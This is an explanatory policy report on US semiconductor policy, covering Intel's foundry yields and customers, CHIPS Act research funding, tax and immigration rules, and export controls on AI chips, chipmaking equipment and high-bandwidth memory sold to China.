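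Intel is further behind in yield, but the published figures conflict. In July 2026 John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc, estimated the yield of Intel's 18A at 85%, compared with 90% for TSMC's 2nm and 50% to 60% for Samsung's (LaPedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). Four months later Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put 18A at 70% (Shilov, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, 2026). He did not say whether he was counting all chips that function or only those good enough to sell (快科技, *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期*, 2026). His figure is still the better one, since he can see the factory's data and has no reason to understate the yield. His lower figure is also a reason to be cautious about Vinh's estimate for TSMC.

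A gap of 20 percentage points matters much more for AI processors than for laptop chips. The part of Intel's laptop processor that it makes on 18A measures up to 110 square millimetres. Nvidia's H200 measures 814, as much as 7.4 of the laptop chips, and a flawless H200 would need all of that area to be free of defects. If defects fall at random and the yields above are for chips of 110 square millimetres, the same factories would get these results on a processor of the H200's size:

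| Yield on the small chip | Yield on an H200-sized processor |
| --- | --- |
| 70% (Tan's figure for Intel) | 7% |
| 85% (Vinh's for Intel) | 30% |
| 90% (Vinh's for TSMC) | 46% |

Real yields would be higher, because defects tend to cluster and companies can sell a large processor with its faulty parts switched off. Still, small chips are less likely to contain a defect, which helps explain why Intel started with them.

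Intel also has few customers. Tan announced its first outside customer for 18A on November 18, 2026, without naming it, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026). *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the customer will use an improved version, 18A-P. Intel has started risk production of 18A-P, which means it is making early wafers before the process is fully proven. Vinh believes Apple will use Intel for its cheaper laptop and tablet processors, but neither company has confirmed it.

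Intel's foundry business earned $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026, about 5% of its revenue. The rest came from Intel's own product divisions. Outside revenue was up from $22 million a year earlier, partly because Intel sold control of its subsidiary Altera, whose orders now count as outside business. TSMC's revenue in the first quarter was $35.9 billion, according to the industry forum SemiWiki, about 200 times what Intel's foundry earned from outside customers that quarter.

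Intel's foundry business lost $28 billion between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026. Its losses are shrinking, and fell to $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel is doing better in advanced packaging, where Microsoft has publicly agreed to use its technology. Intel announced that deal on the same day as the customer for its 18A manufacturing process (Intel, 2026).

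Intel's next chance to catch up is its 14A process, which Vinh expects in mass production in the second half of 2028, the year TSMC plans to introduce its A14. Intel expects 14A's performance to be within 5% of A14's (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*), a modest aim for a company that once promised to retake the lead. In October, Intel gave customers a nearly final version of the 14A design rules, but it named no new large customer for 14A in its results that month (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

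### The research money

The CHIPS Act provided $11 billion for research. By July 2026, the Commerce Department had cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from that money and spent $506.8 million, according to GAO.

Most of the cancelled money, $7.4 billion, was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress wanted the centre to give people with a promising material or transistor somewhere to test it. Only a chip factory has the machines for a realistic test, and a factory owner loses money by stopping production for someone else's experiment. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run the centre. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and planned three shared facilities. Members could have used EUV lithography at one in New York and made prototypes at another in Arizona.

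In August 2025 Lutnick cancelled the agreement. The Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) said that Natcast "was established in violation of federal law" and that the agreement had therefore never been valid. A federal agency needs specific permission from Congress to create a corporation to act for it. Congress had told Commerce to establish the centre, but the two administrations disagreed over whether that included permission to create Natcast. The department also called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund", according to Reuters' *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025).

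Commerce had no replacement ready for Natcast, which laid off its staff within weeks. Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, contrasts Natcast's two weeks' notice with the long wind-down that federal programmes usually get. In April 2026, Commerce published a new charter under which it will run the centre itself. A month later, officials had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, which are all supposed to take part. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost and that the change cost $64.1 million for commitments such as leases.

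The Commerce Department has also disrupted research on advanced packaging, the step in making American AI chips that depends most on Taiwan. In January 2025 it awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It has since terminated one award and paid nothing on another. The third recipient got $11.3 million, completed further milestones without being paid, and stopped work in February 2026.

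The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency in charge of measurement standards, has also spent $347.3 million on 65 research projects, such as reference materials that help factories check the purity of their supplies. By May 2026 it had completed one project, and the 65 projects had led to 91 publications and 25 standards, either finished or in preparation. The work is useful, but its effect on the American lead will be small and hard to measure.

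The Commerce Department now prefers to fund individual companies in return for shares, as it did with xLight. It has awarded $900 million in three such deals, including $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. It has also made preliminary awards of about $2 billion to quantum computing companies. Quantum computers will not help Intel catch up with TSMC or keep Nvidia ahead of Huawei in the next few years, though they may matter a great deal one day.

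### Should the government pay for chip research?

The industry's main argument for federal research funding is that companies do too little basic research because they cannot keep all its benefits. In 2022, companies and researchers told the Commerce Department that they needed more shared laboratories and that chip start-ups struggled to raise money. The Semiconductor Industry Association has claimed that each federal dollar spent on chip research added $16.50 to US economic output. The association lobbies for this funding, and the effect of federal research is very hard to separate from everything else that made the industry grow.

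Public research can create a valuable technology without keeping the resulting industry at home, as the history of EUV lithography shows. In the late 1990s, a group of companies led by Intel paid three US national laboratories to develop the technology. The research succeeded, and today's best AI chips depend on it. But no American company turned it into a product, and the Dutch company ASML became the only seller.

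Opponents also argue that the chip companies can afford their own research. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, more than Congress provided for the whole CHIPS research programme. But most of Nvidia's spending went into products due within a few years, and the company has little reason to pay for a laboratory that its competitors could use. The case for public money is therefore stronger for shared facilities and measurement standards than for stakes in single companies, which private investors can also buy. Natcast's closure raises a practical objection to public funding, because researchers will hesitate to join a ten-year project that the next administration may cancel.

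### Tax rules

Until 2022, companies could deduct all their research spending from taxable income in the year they spent it. They then had to spread the deduction over five years for research done in the United States and 15 years for research done abroad. In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction, but only for research done in the United States.

Suppose a profitable chip designer spends $1 billion on research in the United States and pays tax at 21%. With the immediate deduction, it saves $210 million in the first year. Under the rules in force from 2022, it could deduct only a tenth of the spending that year, saving $21 million then and the rest later. The total saving is the same, so the benefit is getting the money earlier, which helps a company short of cash much more than it helps Nvidia.

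Economists have generally found that companies do more research when tax rules make it cheaper, but those findings cover many industries. The effect is hard to see among the largest chip designers. Nvidia's annual research spending rose from $5.3 billion to $12.9 billion during the three years when the less generous tax rules applied, because demand for AI chips was growing fast.

### Engineers from abroad

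About 40% of the highly skilled workers in the American chip industry are immigrants. The chief executives of Nvidia and AMD came from Taiwan as children, and Intel's was born in Malaysia. CSET recommends new laws to secure skilled foreign workers, as well as more training for Americans. The Hoover Institution's *Securing the Future of Semiconductors* lists the shortage of skilled workers among the limits on the industry's growth.

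US policy has mostly moved toward making it harder to bring in skilled foreign workers. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year under the H-1B program, the main one for skilled workers, and engineers from India and China can wait many years for permanent residence. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for people living abroad, initially for a year. Nvidia can afford that for an engineer it badly wants, but a start-up may not be able to. The same month, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans working on a battery factory in Georgia. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix also need to send specialists to their new American plants.

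Limiting H-1B visas does not reliably create American jobs, although the administration argues that companies use them to hire cheaper foreigners in place of Americans. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies that could not get enough H-1B visas hired more people abroad instead, especially in Canada, India and China. Chip designers could easily do the same because they already have large engineering offices in India and Israel, even though the tax rules now favour research at home. Chip companies' warnings of a worker shortage do look less convincing after Intel cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2024 and 2025, but a laid-off chip tester in Oregon cannot easily replace a specialist in EUV lithography.

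The government has done little to train Americans to take these engineers' place. Natcast had planned to give $11.5 million to seven organisations that train chip workers, but those awards ended when Natcast did.

### Selling American AI abroad

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program to carry out the administration's plan to export the whole AI "stack". Groups of companies propose a package for a foreign customer. If Commerce approves it, the companies get diplomatic help and priority for government loans and guarantees, but they still need any required export licences.

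The largest deals are poor evidence that the programme works. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia announced huge data centres with American chips in May 2025, two months before Trump's order. They already wanted Nvidia's chips and needed only Washington's permission to buy them. While AI chips remain scarce, a government loan may also do little more than move chips from one buyer to another.

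The programme could have more effect on which models and cloud services a country uses. A good test would be whether a government chooses the American package over a comparable offer from Huawei, but governments rarely have that choice yet because Huawei sells most of its AI chips in China.

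## How do export rules decide which AI chips China may buy?

BIS decides mainly by a chip's performance. Since 2022 it has set limits on how fast an AI chip can calculate, how fast it can exchange data with other chips and, more recently, how fast it can read its memory. Nvidia has designed several products to fall just under these limits, and each time BIS has changed what it measures. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell China a standard American chip, the H200, under many conditions. Since then the Chinese government has done more than BIS to keep the H200 out of China.

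### How BIS scores a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which the tariff's bands also use. It is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by length roughly cancels out that difference. Nvidia's H100, for example, does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. BIS uses the highest result at any bit length and ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

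Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. BIS counts only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries use at about 16nm and below. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) |
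| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | about 9 | 6,000 | 896 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The speeds come from the manufacturers' data sheets. The densities of the MI325X and B200 are approximate because they use outside estimates of the chips' area.

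### October 2022: the A800 and H800

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. In October it published limits that applied to every seller. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS probably chose both limits to cover it.

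BIS looked at the link between chips because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips have to keep exchanging partial results. If the link is slow, the chips sit idle.

But a chip had to reach both limits before it needed a licence. Nvidia left the A100's processor unchanged, cut the speed of its link to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100, and the resulting H800 was more than three times as fast as the A100 that BIS had restricted. Engineers can partly make up for a slow link by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

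### October 2023: the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link limit, so a slower link no longer exempted a chip. The bureau presented the new rule as closing loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The limits for data centre chips, in force since November 17, 2023, combine TPP with density.

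| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | any | presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | seller notifies BIS, which can object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | seller notifies BIS, which can object |
| anything lower | | no licence |

Without the density test, a Chinese company could have bought several small, efficient chips in place of one large one and connected them. BIS restricted Nvidia's L4, for example, because its TPP of only about 1,900 comes from a chip of less than 300 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.6. Gaming cards face only the TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded that limit, with a TPP of about 5,300, and the company made a slightly slower version for China.

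The same rule extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later moved part of this requirement into Biden's worldwide licensing rule. When BIS dropped that rule, some companies could have concluded that the requirement had lapsed. BIS restated the requirement in guidance dated May 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

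Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits. It took the H100's full-size processor and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, which left a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. A chip that fast needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below the density limit, so Nvidia had to use nearly the largest processor anyone can make to deliver 15% of the H100's speed.

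BIS had set no limit on memory, however. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it about 20% faster. With the limit on link speed gone, Nvidia also restored the link to 900 gigabytes per second.

### Why fast memory matters more for running a model than for training it

To produce each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, a chip reads the model's parameters, or stored numbers, from memory and does about two operations with each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. With a single user, the H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds per token to read these parameters and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Its processor is therefore idle most of the time, and a faster processor would hardly help.

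In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together each time it reads the parameters, so reading takes little of the time and the length of training depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The training figures below assume six operations per parameter per token, 16-bit numbers, and chips that reach 40% of their full speed.

| 70-billion-parameter model | H100 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the parameters once | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
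| Arithmetic for one token | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |
| Training on a trillion tokens with 1,000 chips | 12 days | 82 days |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it answers a single user faster. This single-user comparison somewhat overstates the H20's performance in practice, because companies serve many users at once and each reading of the parameters is shared among them. In this example, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 300. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, so memory speed matters again when conversations are long.

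Developers also now train models partly by having them write huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Faster memory speeds up the writing, so a limit on arithmetic speed alone separates training from use less neatly than it did in 2023.

### 2025: the H20 banned, then allowed for a fee

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. BIS did not publish the limits, but Reuters later reported that the memory limit was 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next card for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes per second. The licence requirement led Nvidia to take a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips and parts it could no longer use.

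In July the administration reversed itself, and in August it began to grant H20 licences. Lutnick said the reversal was part of an agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. His statement is much better evidence that the administration bargained with chip controls than Trump's later speculation about why Lutnick had been slow to act on Megaspeed. Trump also announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no rule requiring it.

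The government must have collected very little, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. They summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which the company denied. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July. In the next quarter its H20 sales were only about $50 million, although TrendForce noted that it had licences by then. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, remained banned, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

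### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip can read all its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, regardless of their density. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, though its TPP is less than 100 below the limit, and the B200 exceeds both limits.

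The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips that do not pass through the United States, such as an H200 shipped straight from TSMC in Taiwan to Shanghai. The seller must also certify that it meets certain conditions, or promise to do so before export.

One condition caps sales to China at 50% of sales to American customers. Law firms such as Pillsbury describe this as a share of shipments, following BIS's preamble, but the regulation counts the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips shipped. For a single product, both measures give the same limit. The count covers the period from the product's first shipment to American customers to the date of the application, so an older chip that has sold well has a large allowance. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China.

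The cap also gives Nvidia little reason to design another special chip for China. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and memory running at 4,000 gigabytes per second, well within both limits. But a chip sold only in China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. In its summary of the rule, BIS also wrote that a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself doesn't include this requirement, so a chip launched later might qualify once it had American buyers.

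The supply condition, as written, requires the seller to certify that exports will not delay any American order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips, and that no foundry will use capacity for China that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes both the H200 and the B200 on its 5nm generation, which was fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, so making new H200s for China could well use capacity needed for B200s that an American company wanted. Nvidia could more easily certify chips it already had in stock.

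The independent laboratory that checks each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It chooses a sample to test and confirms that the chips' speed, memory and links are no better than the seller stated. This would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip as an H200, but it cannot show what the buyer will do with the chips.

To control who uses the chips, BIS relies on the customer's own checks. The seller must describe the security of the building that will house the chips and the customer's procedures for screening anyone who uses them over a network. It must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military and intelligence users, and companies on the Entity List, may not have access.

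A customer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Chinese companies often publish their models, but read literally, this rule would stop a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing one it had trained on H200s. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what sellers certify, but it would have trouble proving which chips trained a published model.

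The table below shows how the published limits treat each chip. "Passes" means only that BIS will judge an application case by case. The table leaves out the 2025 letter about the H20.

| Chip | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, H100 | restricted | restricted | passes |
| A800, H800 | free | restricted | passes, but with few American sales to count |
| H20 | free | free | passes, but with few American sales to count |
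| H200, MI325X | restricted | restricted | passes |
| B200 | restricted | restricted | fails |

### The legal basis of the 25% charge

The 25% is a Section 232 tariff on chips entering the country, so it avoids two legal problems with the 15% deal. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to process a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state.

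A court might still rule that the tariff is effectively an export tax, since it falls mainly on chips that are re-exported. But the companies best placed to sue also need the export licences, so the question may never reach a court.

The licence rule sets only upper limits on chip performance, while the 25% tariff applies to chips within two performance bands. An H100 can qualify for a licence but falls outside both bands, so Nvidia could send one to China without paying the tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, incorrectly describes the tariff and the licence rule as having the same performance thresholds.

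### Licences, and the chips that arrived

Reports differ on when the United States approved H200 sales to China, partly because reporters use "approval" for several different events. Trump's announcement in December 2025 and the January rule only let companies apply with some chance of success. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the government had approved small quantities for customers in China, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

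*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Few chips reached China at first. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His count included Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August.

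Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia's late-August forecast still left out sales of data centre processors to China. Nvidia expected revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter without them. It then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20, H100 and H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25.

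The sales stopped almost as soon as they became significant. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not rule out starting again. Nvidia has also left the chips out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said more generally that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

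The most likely reason is that Beijing was not letting the chips in. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The BIS rule on remote access, filed the day before Kress spoke, is a less likely cause, because Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes does not include the January policy on the H200.

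The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At about $27,000 per H200, the $2.4 billion in sales would cover roughly 90,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before July unlikely. Perhaps Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong and had not yet counted them as sold, or the two sources were wrong. The lower number is safer to use because it is based on the company's accounts. If all $2.4 billion was for H200s, and customs officers valued them at the sale price, the tariff raised about $600 million.

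Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July its officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in total, and that they should favour Chinese chips for running models. In 2023 BIS still allowed China to buy a chip that was good at running models but poor at training them. Chinese officials now want Nvidia's chips mainly for training, probably because Chinese chips are weakest at it.

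Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips is clearly strong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export limits. At list price, those orders are worth over $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter. If Nvidia delivers them, these cards, which don't require a license, will contribute more to China's computing power than the H200s that BIS has argued over.

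### Bills to give Congress a say

Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Trump administration upended years of broad agreement between the parties on keeping the best AI chips from China. The bipartisan AI OVERWATCH Act, which Khawam analyses, would let Congress review chip licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in January 2026, a week after BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. That version would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

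Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act cite the same military reasons that BIS stressed in 2022. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said that advanced AI chips play "a pivotal role in modern biodefense, intelligence, and weapon systems".

The review would follow the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Commerce Department would send each proposed licence to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by passing a joint resolution. A Senate version described in FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require the department to give 30 days' notice and make certain certifications. It would also speed up trusted American companies' exports to allies.

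The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. The review would mostly delay licences and make them public, which could still embarrass an administration. The Blackwell ban would constrain the president more, because BIS can currently allow B200 sales to China by changing two numbers in a regulation.

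## How does Washington limit China's ability to make its own AI chips?

Huawei can design an AI chip, but to make one it needs machines, memory and factories that until recently were almost all foreign. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits the equipment that Chinese factories can buy, has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024, and tries to stop foreign foundries from making AI processors for Chinese companies. The memory shortage is probably the biggest constraint on Chinese production in 2026.

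### Chipmaking machines

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government let the company's licence to ship one lapse in 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration. Chinese foundries could still buy deep ultraviolet machines, and American equipment for other steps in chipmaking, so in October 2022 BIS began requiring US suppliers to get a licence to equip any Chinese plant that made logic chips at 16nm or below, or comparably advanced memory. Americans also needed a licence to work for such a plant, and US toolmakers quickly withdrew their engineers.

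In October 2023, BIS extended these rules to some of ASML's older machines if a Chinese factory would use them to make advanced chips. In December 2024, it added more deposition and etching equipment to the rules and put about 140 companies on the Entity List. Deposition and etching matter even more to Chinese foundries than to TSMC because Chinese foundries use repeated exposures in place of EUV, and each exposure requires more deposition and etching.

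Chinese toolmakers can't yet replace the foreign machines that Washington restricts. *A New Economic Security Consensus?* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026), a commentary for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, reports that these toolmakers struggle to supply reliable machines and that Chinese factories have created a booming market in second-hand ones.

BIS still allows some sales of equipment for making older chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes an exception in the December 2024 rule for less advanced factories, under strict conditions. But many machines can make both older and advanced chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, note that ASML's NXT:1980, an older machine, can print 7nm-class chips. In September 2025, ASML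 could still ship it to China, even to some sites of SMIC, the country's leading foundry.

### What the Netherlands and Japan allow

American limits on chipmaking equipment work only if the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron follow similar ones. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer deep ultraviolet machines that September, and added two older models a year later. BIS usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its own equipment rules because their governments have export controls too.

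But those governments often follow six months late or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies use the delay to rush in orders for years' worth of machines. Neither country had re-export rules matching the American ones, so a restricted machine could also reach China through a third country. In such cases, American toolmakers lose the sale and China still gets the equipment.

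The export controls also have gaps in parts and servicing. A Chinese toolmaker that can't build a whole etching machine may be able to build most of one and import the rest. The White House proposed controls on such components in its July 2025 plan, but suppliers in countries without matching controls could keep shipping them. Patel and colleagues give the example of VAT Group, a Swiss maker of vacuum equipment. Chipmaking machines also need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. ASML has continued to service machines it sold to Chinese customers, with Dutch licences where it needs them.

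The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2026, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt limits like the American ones, including on servicing. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. It could do this because ASML and other foreign toolmakers use American parts and software. But the United States needs those companies' machines for its own factories, and a foreign toolmaker that expects more such rules has a reason to replace its American suppliers.

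### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. All HBM then in production exceeded the limit, which was two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack. The three companies that make HBM in quantity all use American technology, so BIS could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict exports by the South Korean ones.

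High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to replace because new producers struggle to make it in quantity, since one bad chip or joint can ruin a whole stack. It is scarce even for companies that can buy it freely. According to *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the four largest American AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025.

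BIS gave sellers about four weeks to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China seven million memory stacks in that time. Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 875,000 chips. They estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in all. Some arrived after the deadline attached to non-functional chips, which sellers could export because only the memory was usable.

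### How Huawei got its processors from TSMC

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. A Chinese design company, Sophgo, had ordered the dies as if they were for its own products and passed them to Huawei.

In a letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) puts the value of Sophgo's orders at roughly $500 million and says TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. Based on their figures for Huawei's output, the Ascend chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed just over two million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied nearly all of that production, though Huawei also used dies from SMIC.

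TSMC was poorly placed to catch this because BIS restricts AI chips by performance, which a foundry can't easily work out from a chip's layout. It had to rely largely on what the customer told it. In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Each die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. At the transistor density of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with similar technology, a die that size would have about 44 billion transistors, below BIS's threshold.

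### The foundry rule and the ways round it

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that any logic chip it exports from a 16nm or newer process is a restricted AI chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that the chip is also presumed to be for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways.

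| Way round the presumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets interim conditions |
| Foundry's own check | the foundry packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| Packaging company's check | a packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could temporarily qualify without approval if they let the foundry report their orders to BIS. The transistor limit applies to the finished, packaged product, so a customer can't avoid it by ordering several small dies and having someone else join them. BIS chose process node and transistor count as criteria because companies in the supply chain can check both.

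A drafting problem nearly made the rule ineffective. Its licence requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing rule, which BIS had dropped but not yet rescinded. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might think they no longer had to make the checks, although it believed TSMC was still making them. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, it kept the presumption and made it stricter for some designers.

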